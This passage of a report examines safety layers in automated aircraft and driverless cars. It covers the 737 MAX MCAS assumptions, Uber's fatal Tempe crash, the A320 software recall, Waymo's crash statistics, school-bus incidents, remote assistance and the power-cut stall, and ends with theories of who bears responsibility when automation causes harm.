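The crew that flew the same Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash had the same fault and landed safely. The captain moved the switches to cutout, moved them back, saw the problem return and cut the motor out again. He then flew on, trimming by hand with the wheel. The response Boeing had assumed was therefore possible, but it came only after several MCAS inputs, and the crew also worked through three checklists. The NTSB notes that the pilots' responses differed across all three flights and did not fully match Boeing's assumptions on any of them.

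A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, which raised the stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing repeated the simulator assessment and kept the same hazard class.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Three concerned existing aircraft. The FAA should have Boeing reassess the MAX, and all manufacturers reassess their other airliners, taking into account every alert that a failure could set off. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, manufacturers should change designs, procedures or training. The FAA should also inform foreign regulators. Two more recommendations were to develop tested methods of validating assumptions about pilots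 and to write rules requiring their use. The last two concerned cockpit tools that show pilots which action comes first when several alerts sound together. The FAA should first set a design standard for these tools and then require them.

The need for better methods was already known. The NTSB points out that a joint study by the FAA and the industry found in 2002 that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design.

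### What certification changed afterwards

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 on the condition that MCAS was revised and pilots trained for its failure in a simulator. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the column.

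A month later, Congress changed the certification process. Under the new duties quoted in FAA *Notice 8110.119*, a manufacturer must disclose any newly discovered information or design change that would materially alter what it has already submitted, and the FAA must assess a proposed system at several milestones. These rules suit a case like MCAS, whose power over the aircraft grew about fourfold after the first assessment.

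Progress on the assumptions about pilots has been slower. An advisory committee asked the FAA to review how it assesses human performance, to consider several failure modes together with the skills expected of crews, and to give airlines the assumptions in each safety assessment so that the airlines' experience could be used to correct them. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policy and industry standards.

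Manufacturers have done much of the practical work. GAMA (2023), the trade association for makers of private and business aircraft, reviewed the many recommendations that followed the crashes and made 15 of its own, on subjects that include pilot response times. GAMA published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024 and another for choosing representative test pilots a year later, according to its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. The second is needed because a company's test pilots know its aircraft far better than the average airline crew does. But these methods improve safety only if manufacturers use them, and they come from an association of the companies that regulators are supposed to check.

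The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for large aircraft, standardises how manufacturers analyse system failures, including hidden ones. It deals mainly with equipment, so it doesn't establish how many crews will respond correctly.

Problems with cockpit alerts also remain unresolved. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew alerting system after late 2022. Congress then exempted the two MAX versions that had missed the deadline, in return for improvements that include a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick shaker. In a report published by the FAA (2024), the agency's advisers called its guidance on alerting systems "woefully out of date".

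The same kind of judgement came up again in September 2026, when the FAA was investigating a fault in some MAX jets that can make automatic flight guidance disengage during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. By early October the FAA had decided that the fault was not a safety hazard, clearing the way for the MAX 10, according to *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard* (Johnsson, 2026). The decision may well be right, since pilots practise aborted landings by hand, but it presumably still depends on what the FAA expects a busy crew to notice.

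### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver was at the wheel. The NTSB published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

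The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. To avoid needless emergency braking, Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause in which the system would check the hazard or the driver would take over. At about 40 miles per hour, the car covered about 18 metres during the pause. The system did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The driver could have braked or steered at any time, and an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg. This driver, whom Arizona later prosecuted, had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about one second before the collision. In experiments, drivers take much longer than that on average to take over control.

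Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and blamed Uber's weak safety culture for allowing that failure. Months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and managers rarely reviewed the cabin video that would have shown drivers on their phones. Uber had in effect made the driver its main safety mechanism without checking that this worked, although Bainbridge had pointed out 35 years earlier that people are poor at watching for rare events.

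### The Airbus A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but the jolt threw people and a service cart against the ceiling. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

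The command came from one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces for pitch and roll. Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. According to *Single Event Upset*, by Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC), it ruled out all but a *bit flip*, in which a high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse in a computer's memory. Airbus publicly referred to intense solar radiation, but SIDC notes that no solar particle storm was in progress that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely.

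Aircraft makers have known about bit flips for decades. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Error-correcting memory repairs many flips, but not those inside the processor. Redundant channels can outvote a faulty one, as in fail-operational steering. Software can also keep three copies of each critical value and restore a damaged copy from the others, as it did in the A380 landing gear system that Daniels worked on.

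The faulty computers ran software version L104. The previous version, L103+, was not affected. On November 28, Airbus told airlines to return to L103+ before the next flight. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service, and most were flying again within days. Daniels suspects, though he calls this a guess, that L104 contained a new function with unprotected data and no cross-check by the other channel.

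The pilots could perceive a sudden dive in clear weather and a fault message for the second ELAC. They had almost nothing to override, because the dive lasted only four or five seconds and the autopilot, which had stayed engaged, levelled the aircraft. A pilot could hardly have done it faster. The missed check was on the software update, L104. Whatever review it went through did not reveal that it was more vulnerable than the version it replaced.

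The latest official findings are in EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European Union's aviation regulator issued in July. It calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and says that in the worst case such a movement could exceed the strength of the airframe. It keeps the ban on L104 but allows later versions. *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) reported in August that the NTSB had not yet released its final report.

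The order of events is still unclear. Wise writes that the second computer detected the error within seconds and took over. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, places the dive during a switchover between the two computers. If that is right, the handover to the backup may have contributed to the dive.

The case for a bit flip rests on ruling out other causes, because the altered bit vanished when the computer corrected itself. Barr's theory about the Camry has the same weakness, and investigators in that case had no flight recorder to help them rule out the alternatives. Bit flips are also hundreds of times more frequent at cruising altitude than on the ground, so the A320 recall makes his theory only slightly more credible.

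### Broken parts and wrong beliefs

| Case | Did a component fail? | Did the layer work as specified? | False belief about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Pedals stuck or trapped; electronic fault possible but unproven | Disputed | None established |
| John S. McCain | No | Yes | The crew will know which station is steering |
| 737 MAX | Yes, a sensor | Yes, it obeyed a false reading | Pilots will recognise the fault at once |
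| Uber | No | Yes, including the one-second pause | The test driver will watch the road |
| A320 | Probably, for a moment | No, it should have caught the error | None |

In the destroyer, the 737 MAX and the Uber car, the software did what its designers intended, but designers or managers held a mistaken belief about the operators. More reliable hardware would not have prevented the destroyer's accident or Herzberg's death. It might have saved the two MAX aircraft, but comparing readings with the second sensor already on board would have saved them too. In all three cases, the designers or managers could have tested their belief with little effort, by giving ordinary operators the full set of alerts or by watching a few hours of cabin video.

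The A320 is an exception because its designers didn't depend on a human response within seconds, and the automatic recovery worked. Investigators still have to look at each case separately. In an earlier incident, in 2008, a Qantas A330 dived in much the same way and injured more than 100 people, but Australian investigators considered a bit flip extremely unlikely, according to SIDC. They traced the dive to false spikes in angle-of-attack data that the flight computers' software failed to filter out.

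### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators judge decisions already knowing the outcome, which can make mistakes look more obvious than they were. After two crashes, the missing stick shaker in Boeing's simulator test looks like an obvious mistake, but a large safety assessment contains a great many assumptions, and most of them never hurt anyone. A finding is more convincing if someone raised the problem before the accident. For the MAX, there is such evidence from the 2012 simulator session and the 2002 study, but nobody appears to have predicted the A320 fault.

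Investigators also have to decide how far back to look for causes. In the McCain case, NTSB traced the collision to the Navy's inadequate oversight and listed the steering mode as a contributing factor. An engineer could reasonably rank the steering mode first, and the choice affects whether the remedy is more training or a different console.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Lion Air's crew reported some of the alerts after the flight that landed safely, but few people outside the airline would have heard of that flight if the next one had not crashed. Federal investigators examined the A320 fault because people were hurt, and it might have attracted much less attention if everyone on board had been wearing a tight seat belt. Five famous cases therefore can't show how often layers fail, or what share of failures come from false beliefs about operators.

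Accident files also omit the accidents that a layer prevented. Such events are hard to document, but military aviation has some clear examples. In May 2016 a student pilot in an American F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a supersonic dive. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up while he was still regaining consciousness. The cockpit recording, which Aviation Week published that year, leaves little doubt that he would have died without the system. When stability control or lane keeping makes a small correction at the right moment, there is usually no recording or report, and no investigation follows.

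In the A320 recall, too, nobody has been able to measure how much protection the software added. The L104 update was itself a safety upgrade, designed to protect the aircraft against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. When airlines went back to the older version, they removed a fault that had injured 22 people, but they also lost whatever protection L104 had added.

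## Records of driverless fleets and their remote assistants

Investigators cannot study a crash that an automation layer prevented, but prevented crashes lower the number of crashes per mile. Driverless taxis are the best place to measure this effect because they use their automation for the whole trip. Drivers with partial automation choose when to switch it on, which distorts any comparison.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

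By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
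|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the differences between the two counts, from which the counts can be calculated. The intervals in the table use the exact Poisson method, a standard method for rare events that Waymo also uses for its crash rates. The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

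The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police recorded it as serious, and lists it as unknown if it can't get their report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%, which would still be large.

The reduction varies a lot between types of crash. These are the main types in which someone was hurt:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
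|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published the newest peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, covering Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at junctions. These percentages have hardly changed since, although the distance has grown almost fivefold, so luck is unlikely to explain them.

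Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate matches the American average. Waymo's mileage would fall just short of that even if it had no deaths.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. Waymo then makes three adjustments.

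Comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with the national rate requires counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo hits someone else's car, the fleet's record includes one crashed vehicle and only the Waymo's miles, so the matching national figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

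Waymo also raises the benchmark for injuries because about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. This estimate is national and may not fit every city. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The last adjustment is for location, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its miles it drives there. This matters most in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. More than half of the 1,024 expected crashes come from San Francisco, so an error in that city's benchmark would affect the overall result. But if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have about 75% fewer injury crashes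 overall.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this seems to explain little of the difference. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, injury claims over 25 million miles were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for those built from 2018 to 2021. A car without a driver also has one fewer person to injure. That seems to explain little too, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes was as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

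The human drivers in the benchmark include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those people drive. Its figures therefore show that its cars crash far less than the current mix of drivers in five urban areas, but not how they would compare with a careful taxi driver. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to other roads.

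Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes its miles, the federal report number of each crash and the location weights, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. They can't do the same for other operators using only NHTSA's records, because those records don't include the miles driven. Tesla's figures for FSD can't be used instead, because they cover supervised driving.

### Why the total can't be divided among the layers

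A Waymo trip depends on software that detects objects, software that plans a route around them, maps, staff who decide where and when the cars may run, and remote assistants. The crash total of 183 measures their combined effect, so a reader can't tell from it whether, for example, assistants' answers prevented 20 injury crashes and caused five.

The 88 rear-end crashes include some in which a Waymo ran into another vehicle and some in which another vehicle ran into a Waymo. A car may get hit from behind because it braked for no good reason or because it braked correctly for a child. Someone has to look at each crash to tell these cases apart.

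The NTSB is investigating a crash that happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and crossed quickly between stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. An entry in a crash table would not show that the assistant had no part in the collision.

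Waymo's total also combines every version of its software, so a fault in one version may have little effect on it. A fault that causes no collisions does not affect the total at all.

Waymo's crash total leaves out some harm. Police records include only vehicles that touched another vehicle, person or object, so Waymo excludes crashes to which its car may have contributed without contact. The total also excludes blocked ambulances and near misses with cyclists. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found cases of both.

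### The school buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software version from August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as holding up the bus.

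Waymo updated the software in all affected cars between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district had counted 19 incidents by late November and had asked Waymo not to drive at the times buses pick up and drop off children, according to an NHTSA email to the company (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

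Two months after the update, another Waymo passed a school bus, but this time a remote assistant was involved. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence for January 12, 2026:

1. At about 7:55 in the morning, a westbound bus stopped on a road with two through lanes in each direction to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.
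2. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. While the Waymo waited, a fourth car passed the bus.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

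The Waymo had done better than the other traffic until it received the answer. Five other cars, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus. CBS News quotes Waymo as saying that the school district used to record more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Waymo says it performs better than human drivers around school buses, but a fair comparison would require knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

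The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". The agency opened its investigation in January 2026, expecting it to take 12 to 14 months, and had published no final report by early December. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, because the car was standing still and a fourth car had time to pass before the answer came. The assistant may have seen a poor picture, looked at the wrong moment or answered carelessly, and each of these would call for a different remedy.

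The remote assistant's wrong "No" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car moves in such a case, although a blurred image could mislead both.

In November 2026, NHTSA reopened the question of whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's review covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The update therefore didn't end the problem, but this doesn't prove that the problem got worse, because the first known incident came only eight weeks before that date and the period since has been much longer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

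### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators about their remote assistants. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* contains their answers. The table shows what they disclosed about delay, the time a message takes to travel one way between car and assistant.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
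| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office considers the differences a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That finding is most relevant to Tesla, the only company in the inquiry reported to let its assistants drive cars remotely, at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, and the delay directly affects steering, which reduces the remote driver's margin for error.

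Delay does less harm in remote assistance. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, a car moving at 25 mph has travelled 2.8 metres by the time the assistant sees the picture. But the assistant then probably needs several seconds to read the question and think. The car has to check any answer against what its sensors detect when it arrives, so cutting the connection delay by a tenth of a second would change little. As Markey's office acknowledges, neither research nor federal standards have established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

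All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants help their cars. The senator's office treats this number as a measure of the cars' autonomy, but it is an imperfect measure because a car programmed to be cautious may request help in many situations it could have handled alone. Outsiders need the number mainly to estimate how many wrong answers assistants send to cars. For example, if 3,000 cars each asked ten questions a day and assistants got one in 10,000 wrong, they would send three wrong answers a day. These figures are invented because the companies have released neither the number of questions nor the error rate.

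Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. They make up half of its assistants, and Waymo requires them to have a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objects that traffic rules differ between countries. This concern is reasonable for questions like whether a car may pass a bus, but it doesn't explain the error in Austin, because the assistant was in Michigan.

The companies also told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its automated driving system can reject an assistant's suggestions. Markey's office replied that the car in Austin had followed a wrong answer.

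A driverless car can reject a remote assistant's advice if it conflicts with something the car has detected. If the assistant tells it to go and a child steps out, it should still brake. But a car usually asks a question because it can't settle the matter itself, so it has little basis for recognising a wrong answer. In Austin, the car could probably have avoided hitting a child, but it depended on the assistant to know whether the law allowed it to move, so the assistant's answer decided what the car did even though the assistant had little formal authority.

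### Hundreds of cars in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog.

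Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released the figure in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) gives this timeline:

- **12:00 pm:** The cars detected the first dark traffic lights and had no notable trouble for several hours.
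- **3:00 pm:** Waymo began to recall some cars because its own depots had lost power.
- **5:00 pm:** Requests rose far above the usual level, and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.
- **5:55 pm:** Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or send them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 such retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to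 have counted stops as cars.

Accounts of the harm differ. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and held up firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo by phone, and in one case waited almost an hour for a response.

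About 70 assistants are on duty for the whole fleet at any time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. That is one assistant for every 43 cars in a fleet of roughly 3,000. This ratio is not reckless if cars need help at unrelated times. If each car needed an assistant 1% of the time, an average of 30 cars would need help at once, and the chance of more than 70 needing it at a given moment would be below one in a billion.

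A power cut produces a common-cause failure in remote assistance, because many cars need the same assistants' time at once. If one in ten of the 829 cars in the affected area was waiting at a dark traffic light, those cars alone would need 83 assistants. The remaining cars would need about 22 more, so 70 assistants would face over 100 requests.

The backlog also grows when waiting cars block others, which then stop and may ask for help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An assistant who answers one car's question at a time may not see which cars those are.

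Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup for remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would help only if they could start within minutes, because the San Francisco service stopped less than an hour after requests surged.

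Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. Staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, and cars there request less confirmation before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out. An alert also warns staff when these requests suddenly increase. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check that Waymo introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo will now rely more on the cars' software during power cuts, when the check was used most.

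Some mass stoppages will still happen even if cars send remote assistants fewer questions about traffic lights. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In August, California approved a further expansion of Waymo's service after asking the company how it would protect passengers during such disruptions, according to Huneycutt's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

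### When stopping causes the danger

Several companies told Markey that if their cars can't reach an assistant in time, they go to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) challenges the engineers' reasoning behind this, which is that a car is less likely to hit something if it moves less. That is sound for a car with a failed sensor on a quiet street, but it assumes that everyone else can get round the stopped car.

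The paper collects public reports of cases in which they couldn't:

- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked them.
- During a storm in Austin in 2024, several automated cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.
- In 2026, an automated car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way there.

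A car stopped in the lane remains a hazard until it moves, while the risk of driving through a dark junction ends once the car is across. Stopping may therefore be safer if help comes in ten seconds but more dangerous if it takes ten minutes. To judge its fallback, a company needs to know how long its assistants will take to respond in the worst case.

Moving out of the way can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it. Clearing the lane is usually the right response to a minor collision, but the software hadn't recognised what kind of collision this was. Tandon and colleagues wrongly attribute the additional harm to the robotaxi's sudden stop.

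These cases come from news reports and public hearings, which rarely mention cars that stopped safely. They show several ways stopping can go wrong, but not how often it does. Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand police officers' gestures and spoken instructions, and to accept more guidance from remote staff. Understanding gestures would have helped in San Francisco, where police directed traffic at some junctions, but more remote guidance would have added work for assistants who were already behind.

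### One mistake, many cars

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 concern situations that its cars misjudged. In April, an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it kept its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not improve the driving.

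NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles because they could enter motorway construction zones. On April 19, five Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into these zones, as another had done eight days earlier. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. They had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

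Human drivers misread roadworks too, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake whenever they meet the same cones. A company can correct a whole fleet within days, as Waymo did in November 2025, but it can spread a new fault as widely, as Waymo had done two months earlier. After the events in May, Waymo restricted motorway driving again, and it had not yet deployed a software remedy when it filed the recall in June. None of these events affects the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

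## Who is held responsible: surveys, court rulings and statutes

After a crash, different people or companies may have to compensate the victim, face prosecution and take the public blame. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash in Tempe, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged Uber's test driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. The criminal case dealt only with the driver's conduct, although the NTSB had also blamed Uber's weak safety culture.

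Some writers on automation think the problem in such cases is that nobody deserves the blame, while others think the wrong person is blamed.

### Matthias: harms with nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule about who is responsible for what a machine does. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The user learns what the product will do from its instructions, whether written or implied, and control therefore passes from the maker to the user.

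He argues that this rule fails for machines that go on learning in use:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, so its maker can't predict what it will do.
3. Its operator can't predict this either, and often can't supervise a machine that is faster or better informed.
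4. Some harms therefore occur that nobody controlled well enough to deserve blame.

One of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic by trial and error, a method that involves occasional mistakes. The lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting.

The second step fits today's cars poorly. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software version the company had built and released, not from anything the cars learned while driving in Austin. Waymo couldn't foresee each error, but it could estimate how often errors would occur and decide whether to release the software. Matthias rejects this kind of reply because a statistic can't guarantee that a particular mistake won't happen. That standard is too strict, since a driver who speeds past a school is responsible for taking the risk even though they can't predict which child will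 step out. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a lift maker might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings.

Lauwaert and Oimann, in the handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Another of Matthias's examples supports the second point. If a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. The victim of a road accident could likewise accept that nobody was culpable, as long as somebody paid compensation.

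### Whether existing law already fills the gap

Many lawyers would say that somebody usually pays for the harm. Negligence law makes people liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Product liability law makes a manufacturer liable if the victim can show an injury, a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings, and a causal link between the two, according to *Mind the Gaps* (2025). Courts can assign liability without treating the car itself as culpable. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), they treat self-driving cars as objects and divide the blame among the driver, the company and others in the supply chain.

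*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts how American courts adopted strict product liability from the mid-twentieth century because victims struggled to prove that manufacturers had been careless. For design and warnings, however, the rule has since moved back towards negligence. A victim must now show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design or failed to give an adequate warning.

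The claim that there is no gap in responsibility is weakest when the victim has to identify an alternative design. In Herzberg's case this was easy, because Uber could have left Volvo's emergency braking on. If a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, the alternative may be a network trained on different data, which nobody has built. The victim would need expensive experts to argue that this network would have detected the pedestrian, and a right to compensation is worth less when proving the claim costs more than the injury.

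*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that crashes like the 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash raise another difficulty, because negligence cases usually start with the driver and a robotaxi has none. The paper proposes examining the designer's choices instead. Regulators, however, easily identified the responsible company after the Cruise crash. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

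The law is least settled when a person supervises a computer that is driving. The lawyer William Widen and the engineer Phil Koopman, cited by Mukherjee and colleagues, call this the "awkward middle", where neither negligence nor product law gives a clear basis for dividing responsibility between driver and computer. The legal scholars Rachum-Twaig and Perl have proposed a separate legal role of "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the system had supplied adequate alerts and information about the road and its own state.

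### Elish: blame falls on the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) has the opposite worry to Matthias. She expects people to very quickly find someone to blame, and to pick the operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

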